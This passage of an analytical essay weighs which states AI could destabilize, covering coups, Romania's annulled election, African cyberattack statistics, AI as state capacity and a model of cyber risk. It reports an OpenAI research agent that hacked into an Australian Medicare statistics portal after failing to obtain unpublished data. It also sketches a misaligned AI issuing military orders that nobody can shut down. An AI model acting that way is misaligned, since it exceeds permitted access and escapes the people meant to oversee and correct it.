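Strong states also start from a very low risk of coups. The counts given earlier imply that an average country has about a 2% chance of a successful coup each year, and a weak one has a higher chance. For a strong state to reach the average, AI would have to add a risk equivalent to one successful takeover every fifty years. That is conceivable if AI can soon replace soldiers and officials, but it is a forecast, while the risk in weak states is estimated from coups that have already happened.

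A takeover in Washington could still be worse for the world, and for Chad itself, than a takeover in Chad. That is a good reason to worry about strong states, but exposure here means how likely a government is to lose its authority, not how much harm the loss would do to others.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into a government system in Australia, one of the world's best-run states. OpenAI was using its agent internally to research medical spending, without the safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

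The agent went to Australia because the data was there. A country that keeps its health statistics on paper has no portal for an agent to break into, so accidents like this should be more common in digital states.

The Australian government was slow to find out about the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August but didn't email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found that the government's procedures suited malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognize this new kind of incident.

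The political response was orderly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive and called the direct effects minor. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a regulator that could penalize AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A weak state could pass the same law, but it might have no staff to review the reports, and an AI company would lose little by leaving its market.

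### Romania's annulled election

Romania, a member of the EU, had a much more serious crisis. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom pollsters had barely noticed, came first in the opening round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. Ten days later the president declassified intelligence documents that described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu that used paid influencers and thousands of accounts that had become active shortly before the vote. The documents also described more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round.

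The documents didn't establish that AI was used heavily, so this is mainly evidence about influence operations in general. The foreign role is also disputed. Romanian journalists later reported that tax investigators had found that money from a mainstream governing party paid for one TikTok campaign that helped Georgescu.

The annulment was politically damaging. The president stayed on past the end of his term and resigned in February 2025 as parliament moved to suspend him. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which angered his supporters. The prime minister resigned in May after the governing parties' candidate lost in the first round. But Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won the second round and took office, and the court rejected his opponent's request to annul that result. Soldiers and officials kept obeying whoever held office under the constitution, so the crisis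 wasn't destabilization as defined here.

Disputed court rulings on elections were followed by very different outcomes in two low-income countries. In February 2020, Malawi's constitutional court annulled the previous year's presidential election, partly because officials had altered tally sheets with correction fluid. The opposition won the new vote in June, and the president left office. In Mali that spring, the constitutional court overturned about 30 results in a parliamentary election, which benefited the president's party. Mass protests followed, and in August the army overthrew the president.

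Neither case involved AI. Malawi's army had protected demonstrators and had never taken power, whereas Mali's had staged a coup in 2012 and was losing a war. A TikTok campaign that provoked a similar ruling would probably be far more dangerous in Mali than in Romania, but it is much less clear that Malawi would be in more danger than Romania. The army's habits and the public's trust in the court may matter more than how well the state collects taxes.

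### Paper, cash and low technical skill

Attackers abroad cannot encrypt a paper land register. Costa Rica got through its ransomware crisis partly because customs officers could go back to paper forms, and a state that never stopped using such forms is better prepared to rely on them than one that gave them up.

Some writers on AI governance add that parts of the developing world, though very vulnerable to an attack, may have so little technical literacy that there would be almost no misuse of AI there. This argument is more convincing for local militias than for hackers, who can work from any country. It also becomes less convincing as AI does more of the technical work. The person who attacked the Mexican agencies had Claude run about three-quarters of the commands.

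A state may also stay with paper because of the danger of cyberattacks. In a hypothetical story from the same source, a region tries to build a digital bank, but enemies with AI hacking tools rob it repeatedly until people return to cash. An outside company then sells the region a protected system, and the region becomes dependent on that company. A state could therefore avoid cyberattacks and still be worse off because of them.

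States without digital systems to hack are also becoming rare. Somalia, one of the least digital countries, began requiring electronic visas in September 2025. Within about three months, hackers had broken into the system, and the American embassy warned that they might have exposed the data of at least 35,000 applicants. INTERPOL cites the breach as a sign that even new digital services are vulnerable.

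Having few digital systems makes a state less exposed to cyberattack and infrastructure capture. But it does little to protect against coups, which have brought down more governments than any other threat, because soldiers can seize a palace and a radio station without using a computer.

### What the African attack counts measure

If hackers mostly ignore less digital states, attacks in Africa should be concentrated in South Africa, which has the continent's largest group of data centres. INTERPOL's 2026 report seems to show this for ransomware, but other measures in it give very different shares:

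| Measure, 2025 | Who counted | South Africa's share | Highest share elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware detections | TrendAI | 92% | Cabo Verde, 4% |
| Weaknesses visible from the internet | Shadowserver Foundation | 44% | Kenya, 12% |
| Phishing detections | SOCRadar | Almost 40% | Mauritius, 22% |
| Botnet detections | Fortinet | 9% | Angola, 38% |

(Phishing uses fake messages to steal passwords or money. A botnet is a network of infected machines that criminals control.)

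South Africa has roughly 50 million of Africa's 570 million internet users, or about 9%. Its share of botnet detections is almost the same, as one might expect if botnet malware infects whatever it can reach. Its share of ransomware detections is ten times as large. Ransomware gangs prefer victims who can pay, but some of the difference probably reflects where TrendAI has customers.

A security company's data could greatly understate a country's share of attacks if few machines there run its software. Suppose one country suffers 1,000 attacks and the company's software is on half of the machines hit, while another suffers 500 attacks and the software is on 2% of the machines hit. The company would detect 500 attacks in the first country and 10 in the second. The second country would have a third of the two countries' combined attacks but only about 2% of the detections.

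South Africa's increase from the previous year also looks too large to be real. The Citizen's *Interpol warns of Africa cybercrime surge, SA also affected* gives earlier INTERPOL figures of 17,849 ransomware detections in South Africa and 3,459 in Nigeria. The new report doesn't give South Africa's number, but Cabo Verde's 16,997 detections were 4% of the total, which implies about 390,000 for South Africa. That would be more than twenty times the earlier figure, while Nigeria's rose only to 5,822. A new way of counting, or a few badly infected networks, would explain this better than a twentyfold rise in attacks on one country.

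Egypt came second in the earlier count, with 12,281 detections, but the new report has no chapter on North Africa. Cabo Verde's place is also odd, because the country has only about half a million people and so had about five times as many detections per person as South Africa.

The Shadowserver figure is the best evidence that the concentration is partly real. Shadowserver scans the internet from outside, so its results don't depend on who bought which software. South Africa's 44% shows that it has many more exposed systems than its neighbours, but doesn't show that each system is less well protected.

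Poorer countries also report less. In INTERPOL's survey, 89% of the countries that replied called underreporting a pervasive problem, and INTERPOL thinks this probably explains the low ransomware figures in Central Africa. The data support the claim that more digital countries attract more attacks, but they can't show how safe the less digital ones are.

### AI as a source of state capacity

AI could make low-capacity states less exposed by raising their capacity. In a press release for its *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank (2026) called AI a "lifeline" that could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The argument is that AI supplies what their governments lack most, such as trained professionals and reliable records. Software that picks out suspicious tax returns, for example, could help a tax office with ten good auditors far more than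 one with 1,000. The World Bank expects small, cheap tools to improve tax collection, courts, health care and disaster response.

If so, this could greatly affect whether a government survives. A treasury that collects more tax can pay its soldiers on time and keep a cybersecurity team.

The evidence from tax offices is mixed. In an experiment in a Ghanaian municipality, some property tax collectors received tablets that showed them where each building was. They delivered 27% more bills than collectors without tablets and collected about twice as much money. The tablets used ordinary software, so the result is evidence about digital tools in a weak tax office rather than about AI. In Senegal, tax inspectors chose half of a year's audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the rest. The algorithm's audits uncovered 89% less evasion than the inspectors' did. The algorithm was simple, but the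 researchers estimated that machine learning would have done only moderately better, partly because the tax data were poor.

Machine learning can help governments target aid, but it has limits. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo used it on mobile phone records to decide who should receive emergency cash. This missed 4 to 21% fewer of the poorest people than the alternatives the government had considered, which selected people by where they lived. A complete register of households would have worked better, but Togo didn't have one. The World Bank reports shortcomings in a similar method in Bangladesh and says the method is not yet a solution for finding poor people.

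The World Bank also found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Governments most often name poor or unavailable data as the barrier to using AI. This limits the lifeline argument, because the states with poor records, which most need the help, are the least able to use it. AI might therefore make weak states more capable and still widen the gap between them and strong ones.

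Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI might improve record keeping and coordination and reduce corruption if it supports human oversight. A ministry that lets AI take over decisions may lose the people who could correct those decisions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official can process 20 benefit claims a day alone and 50 with AI, and that a ministry has ten officials. If the ministry keeps all ten, it goes from 200 claims a day to 500, and an AI failure returns it to 200. If it keeps only four, it still processes 200 claims a day at a much lower cost, but an AI failure leaves it with 80. The smaller ministry looks as capable as before until the AI stops working. A poor government under pressure to save money would be tempted to make the staff cuts.

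### Fragile states in long wars

Kempkey and colleagues think the temptation to replace officials with AI is strongest in fragile states with prolonged conflicts. War takes money, staff and political attention away from administration, and it makes delay more harmful. A government might therefore install an AI system before testing it properly, give it military data and let it issue orders without approval.

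Such a system might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its operators didn't intend. The data would help it understand its situation, the power to give orders would help it act, and the lack of human approval would make its behaviour harder to notice. Outsiders might be unable to help because they don't know what is happening in a war zone or can't tell whether an AI system caused a particular failure. If several armed groups claim the territory, nobody may have both the authority and the physical access to shut the system down.

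A state could then lose control of its own command system without any human enemy attacking it. Kempkey and colleagues don't estimate how likely this is and call their argument about loss of control the most speculative part of their paper. Commanders at war may prefer equipment they already trust, because an unpredictable system can lose a battle. Making AI safe may also reduce its speed or ability only slightly, which would leave less reason to skip safety work.

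Mali's surveillance platform is a partial example, because the country's government is at war and uses AI for intelligence work that it lacks the staff to do. But the platform produces leads and dossiers for officials, and there is no known evidence that it gives orders.

### A peak in the middle

INTERPOL says that cybercrime flourishes where countries go digital faster than their laws and technical capacity can keep up. If that is right, the most exposed states may be those with many online services and few people to protect them. They have more to attack than less digital states and weaker defences than strong ones.

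A simple model shows what this requires. Let *d* be the share of government services that depend on computers, and *k* the share of attacks that a fully digital state can stop. Suppose protection grows in step with digitization, so that a state stops a share *kd* of attacks. The share of services at risk is then

$$d(1 - kd)$$

which is highest when $d = 1/(2k)$.

| Share of services that are digital | At risk if *k* = 90% | At risk if *k* = 40% |
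|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 18% |
| 50% | 28% | 40% |
| 80% | 22% | 54% |
| 100% | 10% | 60% |

Risk peaks at a middle level of digitization only if fully digital states can stop more than half of attacks. Otherwise it keeps rising with digitization, and the most digital states are the most exposed. AI that helps attackers more than defenders would lower the share of attacks that fully digital states can stop (*k*) and move the peak towards more digital states. If *k* fell from 90% to 60%, the peak would move from 56% digital to 83%.

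Countries also don't follow a smooth curve. A state that is half digital but stops only 10% of attacks has 45% of its services at risk, far more than the 28% in the table. The gap between how digital a state is and how well it is protected may therefore matter more than being in the middle of the curve.

Two published indices give a rough measure of how digital and how capable a country's government is. The UN's e-government index scores countries from 0 to 1, with a world average of about 0.64 in 2024. The World Bank's estimates of government effectiveness combine surveys and expert ratings of public services and the civil service.

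| Country | E-government, 2024 | Government effectiveness, 2023 | A cyber failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.96 | Top tenth | OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in 2026 |
| South Africa | 0.86 | Near the middle | A suspected ransomware attack corrupted weather service data in 2025 |
| Indonesia | 0.80 | Top two-fifths | Ransomware disabled a national data centre in 2024 |
| Kenya | 0.63 | Below the middle | Attackers disrupted a portal for more than 5,000 public services in 2023 |
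| Somalia | Below 0.2 | Bottom twentieth | Hackers breached the electronic visa system in 2025 |

South Africa has the widest gap between its online services and its general effectiveness, and Indonesia has the next widest among the middling countries. Their failures did more damage than Australia's, as the hypothesis predicts. But Kenya's failure was also serious, and five well-known incidents can't establish a pattern. The e-government index also includes education and telecoms, so it partly measures the capacity it is being compared with.

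None of these failures cost a government its authority. Somalia's government doesn't control much of its territory, but that is because of armed groups, not hackers. A middling peak in cyber damage could therefore exist without a middling peak in destabilization, because weak states face more danger from other causes. With invented yearly risks of losing power, the difference looks like this:

| | Weak state, few digital systems | Middling state | Strong state |
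|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | 3% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Cyberattack | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Total | 3.05% | 1.3% | 0.15% |

The middling state is the most exposed to cyberattack, but the weak state is the most exposed overall. If AI multiplied cyber risk by the same factor everywhere and didn't change the risk of coups, that factor would have to be more than eight before the middling state became more exposed overall than the weak one. If AI also made coups easier in weak states, the factor would have to be even larger.

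### Data that would test the pattern

Researchers would need to measure each country's capacity and digitization before an attack, since a crisis can lower both. They would also need a count of attacks that doesn't depend on a company's customers or a country's reporting laws. They could get one by putting identical decoy servers in many countries and recording how often hackers try to break in. This would measure attempts against similar systems, but not attacks tailored to a particular ministry.

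How long services stay down would be a more practical measure than how many governments fall. If one major cyberattack in fifty brought down a government, researchers would need to study about 150 major attacks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one government fall. Almost every major attack causes an outage, and journalists or outside monitors can often measure how long it lasts.

The hypothesis that exposure peaks in partly digitized states predicts that total days of lost service rise as countries move from paper to computers, then fall as protection catches up. It would be wrong if the most digital states lost the most days, or if the states with the fewest digital services did. Comparisons within a country would also help. If a ministry moves its payroll online one province at a time, researchers can compare late payments in provinces that have switched with those that haven't.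 They would also have to record whether soldiers were paid late and how they responded.
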